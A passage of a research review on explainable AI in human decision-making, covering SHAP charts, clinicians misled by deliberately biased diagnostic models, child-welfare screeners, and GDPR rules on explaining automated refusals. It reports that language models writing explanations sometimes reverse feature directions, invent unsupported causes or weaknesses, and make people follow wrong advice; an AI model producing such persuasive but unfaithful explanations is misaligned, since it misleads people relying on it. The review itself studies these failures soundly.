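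What mattered most was who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 on average. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks and an AI that was right 73% of the time in both of these:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
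| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

A likely reason is that people who know birds can tell when the AI has got one wrong, while people who can barely spot a fake review have little basis for overruling the AI. This fits the argument about verification, because checking an answer usually requires some knowledge of the subject, whatever the explanation shows.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a later, much larger analysis by the same team, limited to generative AI such as chatbots. AI agents searched the literature, read the papers and extracted 1,955 results from 420 of them by late October 2026. The overall findings are similar. People with AI did better than people alone (by 0.53) and worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (by 0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison.

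This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The finding is exploratory, because studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways, and the team tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. The analysis also excluded simple predictive models, so it provides little evidence about charts of feature scores. A chatbot's fluent text may also persuade people by itself. Even if explanations caused the gain, they may not have helped people catch mistakes. In decision tasks the AI alone did better than people alone, so anything that made people follow it more often, whether it was right or wrong, would have improved their results. Vaccaro and colleagues report no advantage for explanations when the comparison is with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

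## Doctors and child-welfare screeners using explanations at work

Most participants in the studies so far were estimating prices or sorting reviews, and their mistakes harmed nobody. Doctors and social workers know their subject, have other information about the case, and often have only minutes to act. Their knowledge should help them notice bad advice, as it did for the participants who knew birds. But SHAP charts don't use their professional vocabulary.

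### The same scores with clinical wording

Hur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations*, tested the effect of adding a clinical explanation to a SHAP chart. They asked 63 surgeons and physicians to estimate how much blood a patient would need for an operation in six written cases. The clinicians answered each case, saw an AI's recommendation and answered again. The recommendation came alone, with a SHAP chart, or with a SHAP chart and an explanation in clinical terms.

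| What came with the recommendation | Weight of advice | Trust score | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 26 | 19 |
| SHAP chart | 0.61 | 29 | 27 |
| SHAP chart and clinical explanation | 0.73 | 31 | 32 |

At these weights of advice, a doctor who had planned for two units of blood and saw a recommendation of six would change the plan to 4.0 units with no explanation, 4.4 with the chart, and 4.9 with the chart and the clinical text.

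The last two rows isolate the effect of communication. Both involve the same kind of scores for the same recommendations, so a more accurate explanation can't be the reason for the difference. Adding the text raised the weight of advice by about as much as adding the chart had. It is less clear what about the text caused the increase. A clinical explanation adds medical knowledge about why a feature matters, which SHAP doesn't compute and the model may not reflect. No group got the text without the chart, so the chart may have contributed little once the text was there. The study also didn't include a placebo text to test whether any fluent medical paragraph has the same effect.

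The bigger limitation is that all three measures go up when people are persuaded. If the recommendations were always sound, following them more closely was an improvement, but the experiment can't show whether the clinical text would also have made doctors follow bad ones. This gap is common. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases where the diagnostic advice was correct, and acknowledges that wrong advice could have impaired people's performance.

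A small Italian project suggests that the concern is justified. Orlowska showed clinicians predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed, along with explanations. The clinicians followed 86% of the predictions, although only half were correct. Even if every prediction they rejected was wrong, they still followed 72% of the wrong ones (36 of every 50). *Which explanations do clinicians prefer*, a paper from the same project, had only ten participants, so the exact percentage means little.

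### X-rays and a model that looked at bones

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger experiment that deliberately included bad advice. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They reviewed descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

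Each clinician judged two patients without AI, then six with a model's predictions. The predictions came from an ordinary model for three of the six patients and from a model the researchers had deliberately biased for the other three. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps on the X-rays.

| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from no AI, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
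| Ordinary model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians lost when using the biased models, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 percentage points to a gain of 7.2, so the experiment can't rule out a useful benefit. Even with a 7.2-point gain, clinicians would have been less accurate with the biased model than with no AI.

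The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. These accurately showed a bad basis for the predictions, which should have been fairly easy to notice because any doctor knows that pneumonia is in the lungs. Many clinicians accepted the predictions anyway, as many people did with the income model that favoured people aged 38.

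One possible cause is that clinicians weren't looking for this kind of fault. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two thirds of them didn't know AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. Someone who doesn't expect a model to use age may see colour on the ribs and conclude that the heatmap is imprecise. Jabbour said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A coloured rib doesn't show that the model is guessing from the patient's age. A sentence stating this might have worked better, but the experiment didn't test one.

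The clinicians could have diagnosed the patients from the symptoms and laboratory results, as they had with the two patients they judged alone, but the biased predictions still lowered their accuracy by 11 points. Their medical knowledge was not enough to make them resist the advice. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) similarly found, in a survey of 33 physicians, that half trusted false AI diagnoses across all the types of explanation tested. In the same survey, 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis.

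### Brain scans and the cost of ignoring good advice

More recent evidence seems to contradict this. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, October 2026) describes a trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which visual annotations helped clinicians find bleeding in the brain. This appears to be the same trial as in the preprint *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), since the number of participants and the design match.

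Gaube and colleagues had 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians read the same 50 head scans in three separate sessions, in random order. They read the scans once without AI, once with a plain AI prediction, and once with a prediction and annotations on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases. The study found that annotations made people less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed a bleed.

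When the AI's advice was correct and annotated, the odds of a right diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. For someone who gets 80% of scans right alone, that would mean about 88%. This comparison includes the expected benefit of a correct prediction, so it doesn't show how much the annotations added. It also leaves out the cases where the AI was wrong.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a review of the field, describes another experiment, which separated the effect of an AI's prediction from the effect of its explanation. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. Only the prediction made a significant difference. The heatmaps may still have helped, since a study of 35 people could detect only a large further improvement.

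The type of picture may matter too. An annotation that marks a suspected bleed shows a radiologist where to check for something they can recognise, much like the maze route that people could verify at a glance. This would also explain why annotations helped most with scans that showed a bleed, since a healthy scan has nothing to mark. A heatmap of the pixels that influenced a network may not correspond to anything a doctor can name.

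Gaube and colleagues conclude that ignoring correct advice did more harm than following wrong advice. This result depends partly on how often the AI is right. The advice was correct for 40 of the 50 scans and wrong for 10. A doctor who rejected 15% of the correct advice and followed 40% of the wrong advice would make six mistakes by rejecting correct advice and four by following wrong advice, even though the doctor is much more likely to make a mistake when the AI is wrong. If the AI were right on only 25 of the scans, a doctor with the same rates would make about four mistakes by rejecting correct advice and ten by following wrong advice.

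So the two large experiments are compatible. In the X-ray study, half of the predictions came from biased models, and the main danger was following those predictions. In the brain-scan trial, most of the advice was good, so doctors lost more by doubting it. Explanations helped most clearly where they encouraged people to accept correct advice. That is useful with a good model, but it doesn't provide the protection against bad models that American regulators hoped for when they called for AI software to make its logic visible.

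Doctors reject a good deal of sound advice from AI. In *Calibrating Reliance*, more than 300 medical professionals made a diagnosis in one of six specialties before seeing an AI's advice. The advice improved their accuracy by only two percentage points on average, and ignoring good advice was a more common problem than following bad advice. Diagnosing first may have contributed, since people who have already committed to an answer are harder to persuade.

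### What child-welfare screeners asked for

Child-welfare screeners have no scan to check a prediction against. When somebody reports possible child abuse in the United States, a team of screeners decides whether to investigate. A wrong decision either leaves a child in danger or puts a family through a distressing, unnecessary investigation. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) spent a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a model for these decisions.

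The model gave each child a score from 1 to 20, based on the likelihood that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. It was a LASSO regression with 461 features. This kind of model is a weighted sum, and training sets many of the weights to or near zero. Researchers often call models like this interpretable because anyone can inspect the weights.

The team first watched screeners work without the model. The screeners spent five to ten minutes on a case, mostly going through the details, and then one or two minutes on the decision. They spent much of the time identifying "risk factors" and "protective factors" and weighing them against each other.

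In a simulated session, three teams then reviewed real past cases with the model's score but no explanation. They tended to disregard the score when it conflicted with their own judgement. One team reacted to a low score only by saying it was "surprised it is that low". The team also said it didn't know enough about what the score meant to use it properly, and worried that people might look only at the number. Another team responded as a designer would hope, taking a second look at a family's history to find out why its score was so high.

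The screeners wanted to know why the model had given a score, how much each factor mattered and roughly what steps it took. They also wanted to know what changes to a child's situation could reduce the risk. They couldn't find that out from the model, because it had learned only which facts tend to accompany a removal from home.

Zytek and colleagues designed five displays to address these requests:

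- a table of SHAP scores for the case, with red bars for factors that raised the risk and blue bars for factors that lowered it
- a "sandbox", where screeners could change a factor and see the new score
- a history of similar past cases
- a ranking of the factors that mattered most to the model overall
- a summary of past children with the same score, including how many the authorities had removed from home

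The screeners objected to the display of similar cases. Their training discourages them from deciding one family's case by its resemblance to another's, a practice that can lead to bias and self-fulfilling prophecies. The team left that display out of the test.

In the test, 13 screeners used the other four displays on up to seven cases each, and said after each case what had helped. They named the SHAP table in 91.8% of 73 case reviews, the summary of past children in 20.5% and the sandbox in 16.4%. Nobody named the overall ranking. The table's lead is probably somewhat exaggerated, since it opened by default and screeners were used to deciding quickly. But they had already preferred it in interviews, and it matched how they already worked. At their suggestion, the final version could list risk and protective factors side by side.

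A comparison group of 12 data scientists and social scientists also found the table most helpful, but they reported relying on the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for the screeners. One had no idea what was going on in a case and deferred to the model. The most common reason the screeners gave for trusting a prediction was that it matched their own view of the case.

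A clinician in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, described the same habit. They would open an explanation if the model's estimate of a patient's risk differed from their own, but saw little reason to if the two matched. This saves time, but when the model and the professional make the same mistake, nobody will look at the explanation that might expose it.

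### Feature names written for a model

The screeners liked the table but had trouble reading it because many of its rows were in a form that suited the software. Zytek and colleagues changed the display to fix this.

| Original form | Difficulty | Revised form |
|---|---|---|
| CHILD HAS SIBLINGS: False | Readers have to turn the statement around themselves | CHILD DOES NOT HAVE SIBLINGS |
| The child's age as a number, plus a true-or-false factor for each age group | An age group can have a large score while age itself has almost none | One factor for age, with the scores added together |
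| More than 400 factors | Most contribute little or nothing | The ten largest, with the rest on request |
| Positive and negative contributions | "Positive" sounds like good news, but means more risk | Risk factors and protective factors |

The original siblings row is accurate but hard to read. The model stores siblings as a yes-or-no value, so a screener who sees a red bar next to "False" has to work out whether having siblings raises the risk or not having them does. One participant found "true" and "false" hard to interpret and asked for plain statements such as "no perpetrator named".

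These changes don't have to make the explanation less faithful. SHAP scores are additive, so if an infant's age contributes +1 as a number and +4 as an age group, replacing the two rows with a single row of +5 leaves the total unchanged. Merging the rows also solved a problem in the sandbox, where screeners could change a child's age without changing the age group.

Rewording can still introduce errors. "Child does not have siblings" is accurate only if "False" means that someone checked. If "False" means only that the database lists no siblings, the new sentence overstates the record. Someone who knows how the county collects its data has to decide which wording is accurate, which takes time with hundreds of features, even if software writes the first draft.

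Some features are puzzling even when they are clearly worded. One participant saw a large blue bar for missing birth dates for two parents and couldn't see how this protected a child. The score may well have reflected a real pattern in the county's records, but missing dates don't themselves make a child safer, and a screener can't weigh them against evidence such as a bruise. Zytek and colleagues conclude that understandable features may matter more to such users than a simple model, because even a weighted sum confused them when its features made no sense.

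The screeners mostly wanted to learn about the case and showed almost no interest in the model. This makes clear wording more important, but also riskier, because a row that reads like a caseworker's note may seem to be a finding about the child when it only shows what moved the score. The study can't show whether the better wording led to better decisions. The researchers used artificial case data to protect privacy, so they had no real outcomes to compare with, and they relied on what participants said about the displays.

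### What doctors need and what patients need

Doctors run into similar difficulties with SHAP. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, professionals who treat heart patients liked the charts, but several found the axis labels and units unclear. One said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." A short explanation resolved this for most of them. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life*, which concerned patients with the nerve disease ALS, likewise concluded that clinicians need additional verbal explanation to understand SHAP values well enough.

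The heart specialists also wanted to see the normal range for each measurement. SHAP's baseline doesn't provide this because it is based on the average patient, who isn't healthy on a heart ward. A dangerous blood value can get a score near zero because most of the other patients have it too. A doctor might make the serious mistake of reading the small bar as a sign that the value is harmless, and a line marking the normal range would help prevent this.

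Many clinicians would rather know what to do with a prediction than how the model arrived at it. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use and act on an output within their existing routine, while the AI experts put more emphasis on technical characteristics and performance figures. Sixteen people are too few to show how common these views are, but the clinicians who commented on the retina pages had similar priorities.

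Patients need different explanations than doctors do. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a specialist examining the bowel may need to know where a growth is and which features point to competing diagnoses. The patient needs to know, in plain language, what the result means, how certain it is and whether it changes the options. The review also recommends telling patients clearly which part is the algorithm's estimate and which is the doctor's recommendation.

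A study from autumn 2026 used a clinical scenario to compare the explanations preferred by physicians and by people standing in for patients. According to the news report *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence*, both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals. This may be because patients care most about what could still change. But a patient may hear "your estimated risk would be lower if you weighed less" as medical advice, although it describes only the model. The screeners, who had been trained to assess such claims, had the same worry about the sandbox.

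Patients are also less able than clinicians to resist a wrong explanation. In a *Nature Medicine* study, nearly 800 people, from lay people to primary care physicians, used a tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning in plain language. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the explanations were much less persuasive to people with more clinical training, though they still had some effect. Clinicians did best when they saw only the prediction, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. This is consistent with the brain-scan trial, because a paragraph of reasoning gives a doctor much less to check than a mark on a scan does. When a patient arrives convinced of a wrong diagnosis, the doctor has to find the right one and also talk the patient out of the wrong one.

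## When a language model puts the explanation into words

Doctors followed an AI's advice more closely when a clinical explanation accompanied the SHAP chart, but no hospital or bank can have a specialist write a paragraph for every prediction. A language model can write one for less than a cent. Several research groups therefore give a language model the SHAP scores, or a picture of the chart, and show people the text it writes. The text is easier to read than a chart, but it can contain claims that the scores don't support.

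### From scores to sentences

The researcher who led the child-welfare study later built such a system with a new team. Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, illustrate it with a model that predicts house prices. It works in five steps:

1. SHAP scores the features for one house, and the software keeps the largest scores. In the example these are 16,382.07 for a living area of 2,090 square feet and 16,216.99 for a second floor of 983 square feet.
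2. The software adds a plain name for each feature, a note on the format (name, value, score) and a sentence of context, which here states that the model predicts house prices. The context helps the language model work out that the scores are in dollars.
3. All of this goes into a prompt that asks for a version people can read. The developer can include a few hand-written examples to set the style.
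4. The language model, GPT-4o, writes that the living space raises the predicted price by about $16,400 and the second floor by about $16,200.
5. In a separate prompt, GPT-4o grades the text against the scores. If the grade is too low, the user can get the ordinary chart instead.

The hand-written examples improved the style but seemed to reduce accuracy. The grader marked every text written without them as accurate, but the writing was stiff, with phrases such as "16382.07 units". With five examples, the texts were much closer to the style the developer wanted, but the grader marked 78% as accurate.

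Some of that drop probably came from the grader's mistakes. It rejected a correct text about a mushroom, and in one set about suspicious PDF files it marked every text as inaccurate. Those texts used words such as "larger", and the grader had no information about typical sizes. The writer can lack the same kind of information, since nobody can tell from "80 square metres" alone whether a flat is large.

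### What a check can catch

The grader agreed with human judgements of accuracy on 48 of 50 texts. It rated one of the 16 inaccurate texts as accurate. The researchers had adjusted the grader's instructions on these same 50 texts until it did well, so it may do worse on new ones. An early version often missed a reversed direction ("lowers the price" instead of "raises") when the numbers were right.

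*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) leaves less to the language model's judgement. The model only extracts each feature's rank, direction of effect and value from the text. A fixed rule then compares these with the SHAP table and sends any mismatch back for a rewrite. Three rounds of this removed 90% of the unfaithful texts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the five language models tested.

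Such checks matter because some language models make many mistakes. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five of them explain 400 unfavourable decisions, such as a refused loan or promotion, from the three largest SHAP scores. GPT-4o-mini gave the right direction for 71% of features, the lowest share, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 99%, the highest. Most of the errors presented a point in the person's favour as a reason for the decision. For example, the promotion model always counted one to five years of work experience in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o-mini described it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases, reasoning that more experience "correlates with stability and commitment".

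This error also affected women more than men. Women in the data were about twice as likely as men to have one to five years of experience. GPT-4o-mini got the direction of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

Other errors arose because the language model had to justify a decision that the scores it received didn't explain. The researchers assigned students to remedial classes if their predicted risk of failing was above 10%. For a third of these students, the three largest scores all pointed towards passing. To describe these cases accurately, a language model had to write that these features didn't explain the decision. Two of the models invented weaknesses instead, telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past".

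The most faithful models in this audit rarely made such errors, and newer models may make even fewer. But the small, cheap models did worst, and a company that explains thousands of decisions a day has a reason to use them.

### A true number with an invented reason

All these checks have the same gap, which is easiest to see with the flat. The model predicts 400 (in thousands of euros), the average is 300, and the scores are +60 for size and +40 for the station. A language model might write any of these sentences:

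| Sentence | Do the scores support it? | Would a check of rank, direction and value object? |
|---|---|---|
| The nearby station raised the estimate by €40,000 compared with the average. | Yes | No |
| The nearby station lowered the estimate by €40,000. | No, the direction is wrong | Yes |
| The nearby station raised the estimate by €40,000 because commuters pay more to live there. | Only the first half | No |

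The third sentence doesn't come from the SHAP scores, though it may well be true of the housing market. The prediction model has no feature for commuters. SHAP computed how much the station changed the prediction, and the language model added the reason from its general knowledge.

A reader can't tell from the wording whether the first or the third sentence is the faithful one. Both give the correct number in the same confident tone. The chart doesn't help, because it shows +40 in both cases and never shows a reason. The reader's own knowledge doesn't help either, since commuters do pay more to live near stations. The faithful sentence may even seem worse, because it doesn't answer the obvious question of why.

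The added reason can affect what people do. A buyer who works from home might decide that the €40,000 doesn't apply to him and offer less, although the model has no information about who commutes. If the model had learned something absurd, a sensible reason would also hide it. Many people already invent such reasons when they look at a chart, and software can now supply them.

Added reasons are sometimes deliberate. Van den Bulck and colleagues distinguish a *description*, which only restates the scores in prose, from a *narrative*, which connects the features to the decision through causes and effects. Researchers have moved towards narratives because people prefer them. The sample text in *Explingo* for a house in a neighbourhood called Ocean View gives its "prime location" as a reason, though the input contains only the neighbourhood's name and a score of 12,039.

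### Seven charts with and without text

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, the largest recent test of such texts, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) gave seven finished charts to GPT-5.6 Sol, a multimodal model (one that can read images as well as text). The charts included a LIME chart of heart-attack risk, a SHAP chart of one patient's risk of death, and a heatmap of a faulty circuit board. The prompt also described the task and the model being explained, and asked for a text in six parts, from what the AI does to what the result means in practice.

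The 128 participants, recruited online, saw all seven charts twice, once with the text and once without. The researchers randomised which version came first. After each chart, people rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they understood how the model works and that they trusted its prediction.

| Average rating | Chart only | Chart and text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I understand how the model works" | 3.61 | 3.96 | +0.35 |
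| Trust in the model's prediction | 3.76 | 4.01 | +0.26 |

Ratings of understanding rose for all seven charts. Both ratings rose about as much among the 75 participants who passed every attention and honesty check as among all participants. An earlier run with 63 other people and texts by GPT-4o had similar results (+0.43 and +0.30), so the rise in both ratings seems robust.

Both ratings are self-reports, however, and people often overestimate their own understanding, as the lenders with the SHAP table did. Someone who confidently misreads the SHAP chart would raise the average as much as someone who reads it correctly. Every participant also saw both versions, so they could easily guess which one the researchers expected to be better.

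The time people spent on each page is also a reason for doubt. The sample text for the circuit board has well over 150 words, but people stayed only about 5% longer on average when there was a text. That difference could be due to chance. The text may have saved them time puzzling over the chart, or many of them may have skimmed it.

The rise in trust is even harder to interpret because the texts contained more than explanations. The prompt called for "any relevant accuracy improvements", and the circuit-board text included a result from an earlier study, in which heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. This result is a reason to trust the system but doesn't explain the prediction. In a statistical analysis, the rise in perceived understanding accounted for nearly all of the rise in trust (0.24 of 0.26 points). But people gave both ratings together, so the analysis can't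 show which caused the other.

In an objective test, separate groups would see the chart alone, the chart with its text, or the chart with an equally fluent text about another case. Everyone would then predict the model's output for new cases and mark which statements the chart can't confirm or refute, such as whether a lower blood pressure would reduce the predicted risk. Some texts should contain a planted error, and some models should be bad, to test whether the text helps people notice these problems. Truss and colleagues themselves recommend comprehension checks, error detection and measures of reliance for important uses.

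### Fluent text and wrong answers

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which people did much better on an objective measure of understanding a model's reasoning when they read a text based on SHAP output than when they saw the raw output. The text didn't change whether they agreed with the model's decisions.

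In their own experiment, 320 people decided whether someone earned above a threshold or whether a student would pass. GPT-4o both made the predictions and wrote the reasons, so there were no SHAP scores to check the text against. People who read its reasons were no more accurate than people who saw only the prediction, but they followed the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

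The mere presence of text may be enough to raise confidence. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested texts about forecasts of a household's electricity use, with language models as the readers. The texts didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of five tasks. In one task, a text about the wrong week raised the models' confidence nearly as much as the right one. In another, the researchers corrupted the input data, and the models caught 30% of the unreliable forecasts without a text but only 15% with one. Because no people were tested, these results are only a good reason to run the same tests on people.

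Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, did test people. In one experiment, 100 students had to find the missing panel in a grid of shapes. The 20 students who had no AI solved only a quarter of the puzzles. The other four groups of 20 saw an AI's answer to each of ten puzzles. Four of those answers were wrong, so each group had 80 chances to correct a wrong answer.

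The students who also read a language model's explanation corrected 16.2% of the wrong answers (13 of 80), while those who saw the answer with a probability for each option corrected 37.5% (30 of 80). This isn't strong evidence that fluent text hides errors, because the overall test of the four groups narrowly missed significance (*p* = .055) and the two groups saw answers from different AI systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers shown with text, and a specialised puzzle network supplied those shown with probabilities. Total accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four groups.

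With logic questions from the law-school admission test, the result was the opposite:

| What came with the AI's answer | Wrong answers corrected, shape puzzles | Wrong answers corrected, logic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's explanation | 16.2% | 47.5% |
| Probability for each option | 37.5% | 35.0% |

On the logic questions, people with the text got 72.5% right overall, clearly more than any other group and more than the AI alone (60%). Their advantage in correcting errors is less certain, because the paper reports the same test statistics for error correction as for accuracy, which is probably a copying mistake.

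Cohen and colleagues conclude only that the best kind of support depends on the task. This is probably because readers can check a written argument directly against a written question, but have to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. Similarly, in the maze experiment, describing a route in words didn't help people notice that it crossed a wall. The probabilities were also more informative on the puzzles, where they were often spread over several options, which showed people that the AI was unsure. On the logic questions, the AI often gave a wrong answer nearly all the probability.

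### The format people like and the one they can check

The layout of a text may also affect whether people catch its mistakes. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of presenting a language model's reasoning. The simplest one that showed reasoning was a series of steps. Plan-and-Solve stated a plan and then carried it out, and Least-to-Most divided the problem into smaller ones. The researchers planted one error in some of the texts, and 50 people recruited through university classes tried to find it.

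| Format | Chose it as their favourite | Found the planted error | Saw an error in a correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-and-Solve | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Least-to-Most | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |

The most popular format was therefore one of the worst for finding errors. A stated plan may reassure people that the rest is correct, or it may give them more places to look for the error. But the gap in popularity is 13 people to 11, so the study doesn't show that people prefer formats that make errors harder to find. Least-to-Most was equally popular and nearly as good as plain steps for finding errors, though people raised more false alarms with it. The difference in errors found is much larger than the gap in popularity, but each person judged each format only once in this task, so every percentage is based on fewer than 50 answers.

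These texts were solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems, which a reader can check line by line, while a paragraph about a SHAP chart gives the reader less to check. The study still gives developers a reason to test how many errors readers find with each of several layouts, since people asked to pick their favourite would have ranked Plan-and-Solve first.

### The case for words

Even so, readers may need text alongside the chart. Most data scientists in the survey about the income model couldn't explain the score axis, and a heart specialist didn't know what a SHAP value was. Text can explain such things where readers encounter them, and it can state limits that a chart can't show. The circuit-board text explained that the heatmap shows where the model found something unusual, but not why. For the flat, one sentence could warn readers not to take the +60 as the price difference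 for a smaller flat, a mistake that no redesign of the bars has prevented.

Explanations in words also reach people who can't use charts. A screen reader can read a sentence aloud to a blind customer, and a language model can translate or simplify it. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, interviewed and observed six home-care nursing staff in Germany with different qualifications and first languages. They argue that explanations should adapt to such differences, since a fixed chart is the same for a trainee and a registered nurse. In the study by Truss and colleagues, ratings rose most among people who said they rarely used explainable-AI tools. However, 59% of the sample said they used such tools at least weekly, which is hard to believe of people recruited online and suggests that many didn't know what the term meant.

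The biggest advantage may be that people can ask follow-up questions. The owner of the flat might ask what the estimate would be with 20 square metres less, or why the neighbour's flat got only 350. A language model that has only the two scores doesn't have enough information to answer correctly, though it could easily write a convincing answer. To get it right, the software has to change the input, run the pricing model again and pass on the result. Truss and colleagues describe an existing system, TalkToModel, that uses the underlying model and data to answer people's questions in this way. They also point out that a conversation helps only people who know what to ask. The earlier study of a conversational assistant suggests that people may not question an answer that is easy to get.

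Adapting to the reader carries a similar risk. Meske and colleagues want explanations to answer "Why does this make sense?" rather than how the algorithm decided, and to prioritise plausibility in context over full technical detail where appropriate. They recognise that keeping such explanations faithful is an open problem. Anyone who asks this question also assumes that the prediction makes sense. If someone asked it about the income model that favoured people aged 38, a good writer could describe careers peaking in the late thirties, and the reader would not learn that the researchers had planted the pattern in the data.

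## A refused phone contract: what the law says an explanation must convey

European and American law both set minimum standards for what an explanation of a refusal must contain. In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a customer known in the court papers as CK. It did so because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. Yet her credit score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). CK therefore had reason to think the refusal was a mistake, and advice on improving her finances would have been of little use. To find out whether it was a mistake, she needed to know how the decision had been made.

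The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had given CK neither this information nor a sufficient reason for withholding it, but the decision left open what exactly the firm had to send her. The Administrative Court of Vienna asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in February 2022, and the CJEU answered three years later in the judgment *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

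### What CK had to be able to understand

The firm has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her personal data it used and how. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

Handing over the algorithm doesn't meet this standard, because it isn't a concise and intelligible explanation. As SmarterArticles (2026) points out in *The Hollow Explanation*, describing every step of the calculation fails for the same reason. If a model consists of several hundred decision trees, a complete account of one person's score would list thousands of accurate comparisons, and CK still wouldn't know why she couldn't have the phone.

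The judges suggested it could be appropriate to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. Such an explanation is a counterfactual, which SHAP scores don't provide.

A firm can't refuse to explain a decision simply by calling its method a trade secret. It has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake, and the CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule.

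### One refusal in four forms

Suppose a phone company scores applicants with a short formula and accepts anyone with at least 580 points:

$$\text{score}=600+10\times\text{years at address}-40\times\text{late bills}-5\times\text{credit cards}$$

An applicant has lived at the same address for one year and has two late bills and four credit cards on record. The applicant's score is 600 + 10 − 80 − 20 = 510, so the company refuses the contract. The average applicant has six years at the address, half a late bill and two cards, and scores 630. The company could explain the refusal in several ways.

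| Form | What the applicant gets | What the applicant can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | The equation above | Work out the effect of any change, given the recorded data and the 580-point limit |
| SHAP scores | Average 630, late bills −60, time at address −50, credit cards −10 | See what counted most against them compared with the average applicant |
| Plain reasons | "You have late bills on record and have not lived at your address for long." | Check whether these facts are right |
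| Changed data | "With no late bills on record, you would have had 590 points and got the contract." | Know one change that would have been enough |

Clearing both late bills would add 80 points to the applicant's score, bringing it to 590. The SHAP score for late bills is only −60 because it compares the applicant with the average applicant, who has half a late bill, rather than with someone who has none. An applicant who took the −60 as the number of points to be regained would expect to reach 570, which is still a refusal, and might needlessly give up.

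In this example, the formula is the most useful form of explanation for anyone who can do the arithmetic, but it is useless without the applicant's data and the limit. As a model grows, the formula quickly stops being the most useful form.

The applicant can use the plain reasons to look for errors, such as a late bill that belonged to the previous tenant. But correcting one bill gives only 550 points, so the applicant would be refused again without understanding why. The sentence about changed data makes clear that both late bills must be removed from the record. It omits that seven more years at the same address would also have been enough, but few applicants would wait that long.

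### American notices and European rights

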